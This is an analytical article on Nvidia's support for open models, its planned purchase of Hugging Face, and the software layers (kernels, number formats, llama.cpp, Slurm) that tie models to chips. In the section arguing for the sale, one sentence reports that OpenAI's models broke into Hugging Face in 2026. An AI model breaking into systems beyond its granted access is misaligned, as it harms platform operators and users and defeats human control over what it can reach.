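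Far fewer terms are documented for open-model developers. Reflection AI's investment agreement with Nvidia isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the startup has to buy Nvidia's chips or design its models for them. Such a clause might make little difference, since a developer that needs thousands of accelerators quickly will probably buy Nvidia's anyway. It also wouldn't bind users, who can run a downloaded open-weight model on any chip with suitable software.

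### Circular financing

Critics call these investments circular because Nvidia gives money to companies that use it to buy Nvidia's products. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on Nvidia chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia records $10 billion in sales and gets a $10 billion stake for $2.5 billion in cash. That is a bargain if the laboratory thrives, but if it fails, Nvidia has in effect given away the chips, and its reported sales made outside demand look stronger than it was.

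Equity investments alone can't explain most of Nvidia's growth. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia added a net $31 billion to its stakes in private companies and sold $178 billion of products. Even if all of that investment had come back as orders, it would have made up about 17% of sales. The largest cloud companies, which have large incomes of their own, account for more than half of Nvidia's data-center revenue.

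Nvidia also supports its customers in ways that are harder to add up. It guarantees some of their leases, and in one 2025 deal it received rights to buy the partner's shares in return. Its credit support includes up to $105 billion tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Nvidia pays under a guarantee only if the customer defaults, but that maximum is almost as large as Nvidia's quarterly revenue. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion by November.

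Nvidia is also waiting longer to be paid. The investor Tunguz calculates that unpaid customer bills rose by 64% in the quarter to July 2026, while sales rose by 18%. Kress attributed the rise in unpaid bills to longer payment terms for certain customers with good credit ratings. Tunguz expects Nvidia to lend more as its sales shift toward companies with weaker finances. Smaller customers can't afford to design their own chips, but they are more likely to need help paying for Nvidia's.

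The SEC is looking into Nvidia's accounting, but the inquiry is at an early stage and its focus is unclear, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). No public information connects the inquiry to circular financing.

The circularity objection applies much more to closed laboratories than to open models. OpenAI and Anthropic receive most of the investment, and they can promise large orders in return. When Nvidia publishes Nemotron, no one promises it orders in return, and some of the people who download the model will use AMD's or Apple's chips. Nvidia can't book revenue from the release until someone decides to buy its chips with their own money.

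The greater danger for open-model developers is that Nvidia's support could stop. It depends on the company's chip profits and on its managers' continued belief in the strategy. Huang, who championed the strategy, resigned in November 2026, and Kress, the finance chief, is now also interim chief executive. Kerravala (2026) concludes in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia can clearly operate without its founder but has yet to show who will set its direction. Meta was the best-known American backer of open models until it pulled back, leaving the gap that Nvidia is now filling.

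## What would Nvidia control by owning Hugging Face?

Owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia more lasting influence than funding open models does. If Nvidia stopped that funding, everything it had already released would stay free. A hub's owner, however, decides how millions of people find, download and run models, including models that compete with the owner's.

### How Hugging Face came to sell

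Rival companies used to share ownership of Hugging Face. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce all invested in August 2023, when it raised money at a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm joined the same round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the large American chipmakers therefore had a stake but none had control, which suited a company whose software has to run on everybody's chips.

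Hugging Face later turned down another $500 million from Nvidia. It wanted to serve Nvidia's competitors equally and thought that too close a bond with one chipmaker would put this at risk, according to Parsers VC's *Hugging Face Prioritizes Openness, Rejects Nvidia's $500M Bid*. This is the least certain part of the history, because Parsers VC mainly repackages other outlets' news and Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has not confirmed the offer. If the report is right, Hugging Face was being very careful. At the 2023 valuation, the money would have bought only

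$0.5 billion ÷ ($4.5 billion + $0.5 billion) = 10%

of the company, and less at any higher valuation.

In September 2026 Hugging Face agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia. Delangue had approached Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, over the summer, after deciding that Hugging Face needed more computing power, support and visibility to keep growing. The National CIO Review reports that they reached an agreement within weeks. Salesforce, which doesn't design AI chips, reportedly tried to buy Hugging Face first.

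Nvidia announced the deal on September 3 at a price of $12,930,300,000. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts this at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. Nvidia gave the terms in a Form 8-K, which American companies use to report major events to the SEC. About $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's stockholders in cash, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a machine-written summary of the filing. If AMD, Intel and Qualcomm have kept their shares in Hugging Face, they will make money from their largest rival's purchase.

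The other $1 billion or so is for stock awards to employees who join Nvidia. Buyers normally offer such awards to keep staff from leaving. But the people who decide what the hub promotes would then own shares in a chipmaker.

Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Until the deal closes, Hugging Face must make its own decisions.

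### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia made three commitments in the SEC filing and a fourth only in a blog post that Huang published the same day, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether executives keep their word.

| Promise | SEC filing | Huang's blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face stays an open platform for everyone in AI | Yes | Yes |
| Developers and users can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose | Yes | Yes, with support for models "from every model builder" |
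| Other chipmakers' products stay supported | Yes | Yes |
| Users can deploy models on several clouds | Not among the three | Yes |
| Nobody has to use Nvidia's chips | No | Yes |

The last of Huang's promises was that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face." This is arguably one of the weaker promises, although noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* calls it the sentence that matters most. Nvidia would gain little by requiring its own chips, because most users of large models rent Nvidia's anyway and everyone else would leave. The more likely problem is that AMD's chips would work on the hub, but a little worse or a little later than Nvidia's. Both "not be required" and "supported" would allow this. Huang promised people a choice of chips, but did not promise that Hugging Face would treat the chips equally or stay free.

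It is also unclear who could enforce the promises. The SEC and investors can sue a company over a misleading statement in a filing, but they have to show that the statement was misleading when the company made it. If Nvidia sincerely plans in 2026 to support AMD's chips and changes its mind in 2029, it hasn't misled anyone. Investors also have to show that they lost money, and Nvidia's shareholders are unlikely to lose much if the change helps Nvidia sell more chips. AMD and the users of its chips would be worse off, but they have no contract with Nvidia to rely on. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a broken public promise might count as deception, but the agency would have to decide to take the case.

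None of the promises has an end date, which leaves Nvidia free to decide that circumstances have changed and stop keeping them. A regulator could fix this by approving the deal only on condition that Nvidia keeps the promises for a fixed term and someone checks its compliance.

### What Huang's resignation changes

Nvidia announced on November 12 that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running the company until the board finds a successor. The announcement doesn't mention Hugging Face. Inside the Suits points out that the three commitments in the filing are the company's and still stand, but that Huang made the fourth personally and no longer works at Nvidia.

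That distinction is a bit too sharp, because Huang made the fourth promise on Nvidia's corporate blog as well as his personal social media account, while he was running the company. Nvidia repeated the substance in late October, when reporters learned of the Justice Department's questions. The company said that Hugging Face would work with other cloud and chip providers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). So Huang's exit hardly changes the legal position, which was already weak.

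The practical change is probably larger, because promises that nobody can enforce depend on the people who run the company, and the next permanent chief executive will inherit a deal they didn't negotiate. Kress told investors on November 17 that Nvidia would expand the platform and make AI more open, more capable and easier to get, in words close to the last line of Huang's September post. IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026), a Chinese report on the call, takes this to mean that the plan hasn't changed. But nobody raised the acquisition directly in the question session, and the remarks quoted in the report don't mention rivals' chips.

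Delangue called Huang's departure a sad day and promised to fight harder than ever for open-source AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026), he spoke amid doubt about Nvidia's strategy, since Huang had personally championed open models. A change of chief executive at the buyer doesn't usually allow a seller to back out of a signed merger.

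Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, worries more about lost funding than about broken promises. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) argues that Nvidia still has a financial reason to support open models, but that Huang's generous funding "will very likely dry up" while the company concentrates on delivering chips. He sees open models as one of Huang's bolder personal bets, and a finance chief standing in for the founder may not want to make such bets.

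### What a hub's owner can do

Nvidia doesn't own Hugging Face yet, and there is no evidence that it has influenced how the site treats other companies' chips. The harms below are therefore possibilities. Hugging Face publicly documents most of the features involved, and all of them have legitimate uses.

Hugging Face's page that lists models shows "trending" ones first, unless the visitor picks another order such as downloads or likes. Hugging Face bases the trending score on recent activity but doesn't publish the exact formula. An owner could adjust the formula to favor its own models, or models that come with a version for its chips. If Nvidia were the owner, it would be ranking its own Nemotron models against DeepSeek's and Google's. Huang calls Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, and on its developer forum the company has advertised its top spot on a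 Hugging Face heatmap, a chart of who publishes most.

Each model's page also has a button that produces code for loading the model with transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp and other programs, and another that lists places to rent hardware for it. Many people take the first option that works. Hugging Face can promote Nvidia's services this way without belonging to Nvidia, as it did in 2024 when it added a shortcut for training models on Nvidia's DGX Cloud. But an independent Hugging Face had both the freedom and a reason to offer Google or AMD the same deal.

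Hardware labels affect people who run models at home. A user can enter a graphics card or laptop in the site's settings, and pages with GGUF files then show which quantized versions should fit in its memory. For an 8 GB card, the labels would show that the 3.9 GB version of the 7-billion-parameter example model should fit and the 14 GB version should not. The labels only work for hardware on Hugging Face's list, so the owner of a new AMD card that isn't listed would get no guidance and may blame the card.

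Hugging Face also sells access to models that other companies run. A developer sends a request to Hugging Face, which passes it to one of several inference providers and handles the billing. Some of these providers use Nvidia's chips, while others, such as Cerebras, design their own. The developer can name a provider or let Hugging Face choose by speed, price or an order of preference.

The owner of Hugging Face can choose the rule that decides which provider gets requests from developers who haven't picked one. Suppose one provider runs a model on Nvidia's chips at 100 tokens a second and charges $0.60 per million tokens, while another runs the same model on its own chips at 300 tokens a second and charges $0.80. Defaulting to the fastest provider would send all of these requests to the second company, while defaulting to the cheapest would send them all to the first. Either rule is easy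 to defend, and neither requires anybody to use Nvidia's chips.

A kernel is a small, low-level program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, on one kind of chip. Hugging Face hosts ready-built optimized kernels, and its software can fetch the right one for the user's machine. If the kernel for a new type of model arrives in a week for Nvidia's chips and in three months for AMD's, AMD's chips will look slow in the meantime, even though Hugging Face nominally supports them.

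Nvidia would also set the price of storage. Public models get free storage within limits, and large projects can ask for more, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its two petabytes of data. Nvidia could reserve the largest allowances for developers who train on its chips. It could also start charging everyone, which would hurt nonprofits and hobbyists much more than a large company like Alibaba.

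The terms of service let Hugging Face remove files and close accounts, as any host needs to. An owner could also use those terms to remove an unwelcome competitor, although Nvidia has promised that people can keep uploading what they choose. Governments may restrict uploads more than Nvidia does. The September filing includes a warning to investors that government restrictions on open models could affect the platform, according to secwatch.observer.

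Finally, Nvidia would control Hugging Face's usage data. Outsiders see download totals, but Hugging Face can see which account or network address requested which file, and when. Its download library also reports the user's version of PyTorch, the most common software for building models, unless the user turns this off. Versions built for AMD's chips often have "rocm" in their names, so the logs give some idea of who is using AMD.

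Hugging Face's data would give Nvidia very good sales leads. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* argues that Nvidia could see from the hub which architectures and model sizes are catching on, often months before that demand turns into GPU orders. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) also expects the data to be valuable. Users would get some of the benefit, because Nvidia could design better chips if it knew what people were about to run. AMD could also use the data to design better chips, but it wouldn't have access to it.

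The promises deal with few of these levers directly:

| Lever | Do the promises cover it? | How could outsiders detect a bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Search and trending order | No | Record the rankings daily and compare them with likes and downloads |
| Default code and deploy buttons | Partly: other clouds and chips must remain available, in any order | Save copies of model pages; read the code for the snippets, much of which is public |
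| Hardware labels | Partly: "support" might include them | Compare the site's list of chips with manufacturers' specifications |
| Routing of paid inference | Partly: other providers must remain available, but not as the default | Send identical requests and record which provider answers |
| Optimized kernels | Partly: other chips stay supported, at no stated speed | Count the kernels for each chip, note their release dates and time them |
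| Storage allowances | No | Difficult, because most recipients don't publish their terms |
| Terms of service | Partly: uploads and downloads continue | Compare old and new versions; keep a log of removed models |
| Download data | No | Almost impossible from outside |

Most of these checks require researchers to record rankings, defaults and release dates before the deal closes. If AMD's kernels arrive a month after Nvidia's in 2028, the delay could be a sign of bias, or it could already have existed in 2026, when Nvidia had far more users and engineers. It would be hard to tell which without the earlier record.

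Even good records wouldn't settle every case. If Nvidia's models climbed the trending list in 2027, Nvidia might have changed the formula or released better models. An outsider could estimate how much likes and downloads affected a model's rank before the sale, then test whether the same rule predicts the rankings afterward. If Nvidia's models consistently rank higher than the old rule predicts while other developers' models don't, the difference would warrant investigation.

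SiliconANGLE suggests watching for some of the same things over the following year, such as whether documentation treats rival chips equally. It also asks whether Hugging Face's team will keep the right to set hub policy independently. That right may matter more than any single feature, since an independent team could refuse to change the defaults. Huang doesn't guarantee it in his post, where he says only that the team will apply its "passion and expertise" on a larger scale and keep the brand.

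### The case for selling to Nvidia

Hugging Face gives away a service that is expensive to run, and earns about $150 million a year. Nvidia earns that much in about three hours, so it could easily afford far more storage, bandwidth and staff for Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) suggests that Hugging Face could also absorb any unused cloud capacity from the computing deals that Nvidia has guaranteed for its customers. This would be easy because Hugging Face's paid hosting already uses Nvidia's GPUs.

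In his post, Huang promises help with running and testing models, and with reliability and safety. Better security would be welcome after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

This is a good case for giving Hugging Face a rich owner, but it doesn't show that the owner should be a chipmaker, since Salesforce has plenty of money too. A group of chipmakers could also have shared the costs, as they shared the 2023 funding round, though such groups tend to move slowly and Delangue seems to have wanted help soon.

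Nvidia is wealthy, but it might not give Hugging Face much attention, because Hugging Face's sales would be only about 0.03% of its own. If Lambert is right that Nvidia will now concentrate on its main business, neglect could be a bigger risk for the hub than deliberate bias. A slow decline would also be harder to complain about, because it would affect everybody.

The main argument for trusting Nvidia is that it has a reason to be fair. SiliconANGLE argues that the $12.93 billion mostly buys developers' trust, which Nvidia would lose if the hub started to favor its chips. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, similarly told Axios that a neutral hub keeps its developers. StorageReview explains that companies value Hugging Face partly because it works with so many chips and clouds. A hub that served only Nvidia's customers would be worth much less, even to Nvidia.

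This argument is right about an open takeover of the hub, but the sum at stake is less impressive next to Nvidia's chip business. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia recovers the purchase price with

$12.93 billion ÷ 0.75 ≈ $17.2 billion

of extra chip sales, or about two weeks' worth at the current rate. If favoring its own chips on the hub raised Nvidia's sales by 4% for a single year, the deal would pay for itself even if every user then left.

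A website's defaults probably couldn't add 4% today. The large cloud companies that account for more than half of Nvidia's data-center revenue don't choose chips from a menu on Hugging Face, and Nvidia already sells everything it can make, so it has little to gain for now from tilting the hub toward its own chips. It would be more tempted if the shortage ended and it had to compete for smaller customers, who do rely on the hub's defaults, and that would be the first real test of a promise made in 2026.

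The threat of losing users would also restrain Nvidia only if users noticed what it changed. People would leave a hub that deleted AMD's models, but few would leave over a different default provider or a late kernel release. SiliconANGLE's argument is therefore strongest where outsiders can measure what the hub does, and weakest for storage and data, which are harder for outsiders to measure.

### Rivals and other critics

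Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Huang's departure could weaken open models and strengthen developers of closed ones. On that view, the danger is too little involvement by Nvidia. In France, where Hugging Face's three founders come from, the worry is who owns the company. Economy minister Roland Lescure called the deal a "wake-up call", according to Jon Peddie Research.

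Hugging Face maintains software for Intel's, AMD's, Amazon's and Google's chips, often together with engineers from those companies. For that software to work with a new chip on the day it goes on sale, the chip's designer has to tell Hugging Face about it beforehand. Under Nvidia's ownership, rivals such as AMD would be describing their unreleased products to a division of Nvidia.

Nvidia could agree to keep that information from its own chip designers, as companies that both supply and compete with one another often do. But if AMD didn't believe the agreement was working, it would share less, and support for its chips on Hugging Face would get worse even if Nvidia changed no rankings or defaults.

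## How does software tie open models to particular chips?

AMD needs Hugging Face's cooperation because a model's files don't include fast code for AMD's chips. Developers have to write that code for each kind of chip, and for most new models they write it for Nvidia's chips first.

### From an operation to a chip

A language model is a long sequence of simple operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers or adding two lists. In *Vulkan Machine Learning in ggml/llama.cpp* (2026), Nvidia engineer Jeff Bolz lists more than a thousand operations per token for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

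Each operation runs as a kernel. To write a fast kernel for multiplying grids, a programmer has to decide how to cut the grids into tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory and what order to fetch them in. The best choices vary even between chips from the same company. FlashAttention-2, a popular kernel for the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, reached only about 35% of the H100's peak speed. Its developers then rewrote it for that chip and reached about 75%.

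CUDA includes libraries that Nvidia has built up over almost twenty years, along with the language and compiler for writing new kernels. Few model developers use CUDA directly. Most write in PyTorch, a Python framework that Meta started. When their code multiplies two grids, PyTorch calls a kernel suited to the chip. The kernel usually comes from a CUDA library on an Nvidia chip, and from an equivalent ROCm library on an AMD chip. The developer writes the same line of code for either chip.

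This works well for common operations. If a developer invents a new one, no library has a kernel for it, and PyTorch has to combine smaller operations, which is slow. The developer can write a kernel in CUDA, which is fast but runs only on Nvidia's chips, or in Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021. A Triton programmer describes what to do with one tile, and the compiler handles the details for an Nvidia or an AMD chip. PyTorch can also write Triton kernels automatically. But a Triton kernel that runs on both companies' chips may be fast on only one of them, because the best tile sizes differ.

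vLLM sits on top of all this. It relies on PyTorch for most operations and substitutes specialized kernels for the slowest ones. It supports Nvidia's, AMD's, Intel's and Google's chips, but each specialized kernel needs a counterpart on every one of them.

| Part | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | vLLM | vLLM | vLLM, with Google's add-on |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch | JAX (Google's own) or PyTorch |
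| Language for kernels | CUDA, Triton | HIP (AMD's near-copy of CUDA), Triton | Pallas |
| Ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | rocBLAS, MIOpen | Mostly generated by XLA, Google's compiler |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | RCCL | Built into XLA |

Developers tune their software for the chips they own. When DeepSeek published some of its kernels in February 2025, they were for the generation of Nvidia chips on which it had trained its models, so AMD's engineers had to write their own.

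People also depend on kernels from chipmakers other than Nvidia. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) compares runtimes for phones, many of which contain a small AI accelerator from Qualcomm. Three of the runtimes pass the accelerator's work to Qualcomm's software, so they all use the same kernels. llama.cpp's contributors write their own kernels publicly. *ExecuTorch* (2026) describes PyTorch's runtime for phones, which uses a library from Google and another from Arm to run models on ordinary processors.

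### Number formats

A developer can also tie a model to a chip through the way it stores the weights. Nvidia's newest chips do arithmetic directly on NVFP4, the 4-bit format in which Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super. Each weight takes one of a few values between −6 and 6, and each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which comes to

4 + 8 ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per weight.

(One more scaling factor for each whole grid adds almost nothing.) MXFP4, a standard that several companies including Nvidia and AMD agreed on, uses the same 4-bit values in blocks of 32, which comes to 4.25 bits per weight. Its scaling factors must be powers of two, which makes it less precise.

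Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.9. Since the largest 4-bit value is 6, the ideal scaling factor is 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15. The nearest powers of two are 0.125, which can represent values only up to 0.75, and 0.25, which rounds the weight to 1.0. NVFP4 allows a factor of about 0.156, which rounds the weight to 0.94.

AMD's MI355X, a data-center chip from 2025, handles MXFP4 directly but not NVFP4. To run an NVFP4 model on it, a runtime has to unpack the weights into a larger format before multiplying them. The model still takes up less memory, but the chip can't use its fast 4-bit arithmetic. Converting the file to MXFP4 is another option, but it adds some rounding. Nvidia's older H100 also has to work with unpacked weights, because it has no 4-bit arithmetic.

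Two chips' number formats can differ even when their names are nearly the same. AMD's MI300X uses a variant of the usual 8-bit format in which the same eight bits stand for half the value they do on Nvidia's H100. A runtime that ignored this would produce nonsense, so vLLM doubles the scaling factors when it loads a model saved in the usual format on an MI300X. AMD switched to the usual format in its next generation of chips.

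A developer can avoid most of this by choosing a neutral format. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in MXFP4, for example.

### Where a port loses speed

If a backend has no kernel for some operation, the model can usually still run. llama.cpp, for example, checks which operations each backend supports and runs the rest on the CPU. But moving data between the chip and the CPU takes time. Suppose a model needs 20 milliseconds per token, and each of its 32 layers has one unsupported operation. If each switch to the CPU and back adds half a millisecond, the total rises to 36 milliseconds, and the speed falls from 50 tokens a second to 28.

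Even when a kernel is available, it may suit another chip better. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-center chips use groups of 64. A kernel that gives each group only enough work for 32 threads leaves half of each AMD group idle.

The largest gains often come from combining operations. A model typically rescales a list of numbers and immediately multiplies it by another list. If two separate kernels do this, the first writes its result to memory and the second reads it back. A fused kernel does both steps in one pass. Bolz describes fusing many such pairs in llama.cpp's Vulkan backend and removing unnecessary pauses between operations. In one repeating part of gpt-oss-20b, 35 operations now need 12 pauses. The model ran more than 50% faster on the same Nvidia graphics card, with the same weights.

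Software can therefore matter as much as a new generation of chips. *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024) also found large differences between runtimes on the same chip. On Nvidia's A100, Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM beat vLLM, and llama.cpp was slowest. That ranking is two years old, and all three programs have changed a lot since, but it illustrates the advantage of a runtime written by the chip's designer.

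### Who writes llama.cpp

The best evidence on who does this work comes from Lee and colleagues, who examined all 7,681 changes that llama.cpp's maintainers accepted from March 2023 to March 2026. They sorted the changes mostly by the files each one modified, so a change could count toward a backend, a model, the conversion tools or several of these.

They then assigned each author to a company or other group. They went first by membership in the project's own GitHub organization, then by the domain of the author's email address, and then by the employer listed on the author's GitHub profile. If none of these helped, they recorded the author as unknown. An Nvidia engineer with a private email address and an empty profile would not count toward Nvidia, so company shares are more likely to be too low than too high.

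People working on GPUs and other accelerators soon came to dominate the changes to hardware support. Volunteers' share of all changes fell from about 65% to 30% as companies and the core team did more. The CUDA backend received the most attention:

| Backend | Accepted changes | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA (Nvidia) | About 800 | 24.3% |
| Metal (Apple) | About 420 | 8.7% |
| SYCL (Intel) | About 280 | 4.5% |
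| CANN (Huawei) | About 130 | 6.3% |

The download figures cover ready-built versions from the project's GitHub page. They exclude people who get llama.cpp through LM Studio or Ollama, who are probably most of its users.

The core team and other contributors wrote most of the 800 CUDA changes, while Nvidia's engineers wrote few. The most active individual was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Because Nvidia has so many users, people outside the company do most of the maintenance on its backend.

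AMD's language, HIP, has an equivalent for almost every CUDA command, and MUSA, from the Chinese graphics card maker Moore Threads, works in a similar way. AMD could therefore add a short file that replaces each CUDA command with its HIP equivalent, and compile most of the same code for its chips. The 800 changes also partly benefit AMD, although their authors mostly tuned them for Nvidia's hardware. However, AMD gets new features after somebody has written them for CUDA.

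### The Vulkan extension

Vulkan is an open standard and the obvious way to avoid depending on CUDA. Yet Nvidia's share of the changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan backend rose from near zero before late 2024 to about half by early 2026. Lee and colleagues interpret this as an attempt by Nvidia to steer the neutral alternative toward its own hardware. Their main example is a change from late 2024.

Modern GPUs contain special circuits for multiplying small grids of numbers, called matrices. Programs that use Vulkan reach these circuits through an extension, a feature that a chip's driver may or may not offer. The industry group behind Vulkan has approved an extension for this purpose, VK_KHR_cooperative_matrix. Nvidia has its own, more powerful extension, VK_NV_cooperative_matrix2, and an Nvidia engineer added support for it to llama.cpp.

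Vulkan's proposal for the extension, *VK_NV_cooperative_matrix2*, explains how it improves on the KHR version. With the KHR version, programmers have to break large grids into small ones themselves and, if the weights are quantized, unpack them into temporary memory before multiplying. The NV version lets the driver divide the grids and unpack the weights as it loads them. This suits llama.cpp well, since most of its users run quantized models. *Machine Learning in Vulkan with Cooperative Matrix 2* (Bolz, 2025) uses llama.cpp to explain why Nvidia wanted the new features.

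As a result, a neutral backend had a faster path that only Nvidia's customers could use. The path mainly speeds up processing prompts, when the model multiplies large matrices, and helps less with generating replies one token at a time. Someone with an AMD card would notice the slower speed mostly with long documents.

Later work makes the example less damning. Another contributor immediately asked whether a version for every vendor's chips could follow. Ruben Ortlam, the backend's original author, who goes by 0cc4m (2024), had that KHR version under review by the end of November 2024, with Bolz among the reviewers, and rillomas (2025) later enabled it for a new generation of Intel GPUs. The backend still works on any chip with basic Vulkan support and uses extensions only where they are available, so Nvidia's change took nothing away from AMD's users.

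The NV extension is no longer strictly exclusive to Nvidia either, although Lee and colleagues describe it that way. In June 2025, Ferramentas Linux's *RADV Driver Adds Support for VK_NV_cooperative_matrix2* (2025) reported partial, experimental support in the open-source driver for AMD's cards. Fuchsia's copy of the driver's code, *radv_physical_device*, contains a check for the extension. Partial support may not help llama.cpp, which uses many of the extension's features together.

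The KHR extension similarly grew out of an Nvidia extension from 2019, and Vulkan's *VK_KHR_cooperative_matrix* credits three engineers from Nvidia, one from Arm and one from AMD. The industry took about four years to turn Nvidia's feature into a shared one. If the newer extension follows the same course, rivals will eventually get it, but Nvidia's customers will have had it for years and Nvidia's engineers will have designed most of it.

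We can't tell from counts of code changes whether this is steering. A corrected typo and a kernel that doubles a model's speed each count as one change. The data also end in March 2026, so they show the share at half for only a few months. Most importantly, the count doesn't separate changes that help only Nvidia from those that help everyone. Many of Bolz's fused kernels should also run on AMD's and Intel's chips, although Bolz presents results only for an Nvidia card. A better test would be to run each version of llama.cpp on all three companies' cards and see whose speed improved. Nobody seems to have published results from such a test.

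### Who adds new models, and who approves the code

Model developers write little of the code that makes their models run in llama.cpp. Lee and colleagues found that, across the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the median developer had contributed none of the changes. Developers wrote 6.7% of this code in total, while the core team wrote 34.4% and people of unknown affiliation wrote 30.2%. Only seven companies contributed anything, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among them.

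Some of the unknown authors may well work for model developers, so the true figure could be higher than 6.7%. Lee and colleagues also contrast the median of zero with a median of 40 changes per hardware backend, which they attribute in their discussion to chipmakers. But the 40 includes changes by anyone, while the zero includes only the developer's own. A fair comparison is 40 changes for a typical backend and 5 for a typical model family. Backends are also much larger than model families.

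The finding still matters for choosing a chip, because volunteers and the core team decide on which backends a new model works first.

Most of that core team now works for Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls that Gerganov's first release notes described llama.cpp as "hacked in an evening". A few months later, Gerganov founded ggml.ai with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The company had no clear business model, and its team joined Hugging Face on February 20, 2026. The code kept its permissive license, and Hugging Face promised in *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) that the team would keep working on it full time.

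Hugging Face's engineers had already helped to build the script that converts models into GGUF and the feature that downloads them straight from the hub. If Nvidia's purchase closes, the people who review AMD's, Intel's and Apple's changes to llama.cpp will be Nvidia employees. They could delay a rival's code by reviewing it last. Outsiders could check for such delays, because GitHub records when a contributor submits each change and when a maintainer accepts it.

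### What a scheduler decides

Nvidia has also bought job-scheduling software, which decides which jobs in a data center run next, on which chips, and which have to wait or stop. The software matters most to developers who train models and to companies that serve them on many machines.

A training job that needs 64 accelerators can't start with 60, because the chips exchange results after every step. The scheduler has to hold chips back until all 64 are free, though it may let short jobs use them in the meantime. It also chooses where to run each job. An eight-chip job will run faster on chips in one rack with fast links between them than on chips spread across the building, but the scheduler can only make that choice if somebody has written code to describe that type of network.

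Nvidia completed its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, in December 2024 for a reported $700 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia finalizes acquisition of AI software firm Run:ai, takes software open source*. Run:ai's software supported only Nvidia's chips. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that American officials feared Nvidia would suppress the software to protect its sales, because it helps companies manage with fewer GPUs.

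Nvidia released Run:ai's scheduler as open-source software under the name KAI. It then gave KAI to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which accepted it in December 2025, according to CNCF's *KAI Scheduler*. The foundation also looks after Kubernetes, the standard software for managing programs across many servers. CNCF's *The future of AI is community driven and open* (2026), a post written from Nvidia's point of view, says that contributors will now set KAI's direction. KAI's installation guide mentions AMD's GPUs as supported, but it also lists Nvidia's GPU Operator, a package for managing Nvidia's chips, as a prerequisite. A data center with only AMD chips would presumably need a workaround.

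SchedMD is the more important purchase because its scheduler, Slurm, already ran on many companies' chips. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2026 that, by SchedMD's own estimate, Slurm helps run about 60% of the world's supercomputers. Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use it for some tasks, including parts of training. When Nvidia announced the purchase in December 2025, it promised to keep Slurm open-source and "vendor-neutral".

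Five people in AI and supercomputing told Cherney and Nellis they feared Nvidia would quietly favor itself, for example by updating Slurm for its own chips before AMD's. They pointed to Bright Computing, a maker of cluster-management software that Nvidia bought in 2022. They said its software still worked with other chips but ran worse on them without extra effort. Nvidia denied this, and neither side offered measurements. Other Slurm users had no immediate concerns, and some hoped Nvidia would pay for overdue improvements.

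Slurm's plans after the sale look fairly neutral. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) lists improvements for Slingshot, an HPE network that competes with Nvidia's InfiniBand, and early support for Nvidia's NVLink in a companion tool. But the update was for a meeting of HPE Cray supercomputer users, so it was bound to include Slingshot. A harder test, which one engineer suggested to Cherney and Nellis, is to compare how quickly Slurm supports AMD's new chips with how quickly it supports Nvidia's own technology. Reuters has since reported that the Justice Department is reviewing both purchases.

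### How portable are open models in practice?

Large laboratories such as Anthropic, which also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, can clearly do without CUDA. They can afford it because the cost of a port doesn't depend much on how many chips it will run on. If porting a model takes $5 million of engineers' time and cuts the cost of chips by 20%, it pays for anyone who spends more than

$5 million ÷ 0.20 = $25 million

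on chips. A smaller company would do better to stay with whatever already works.

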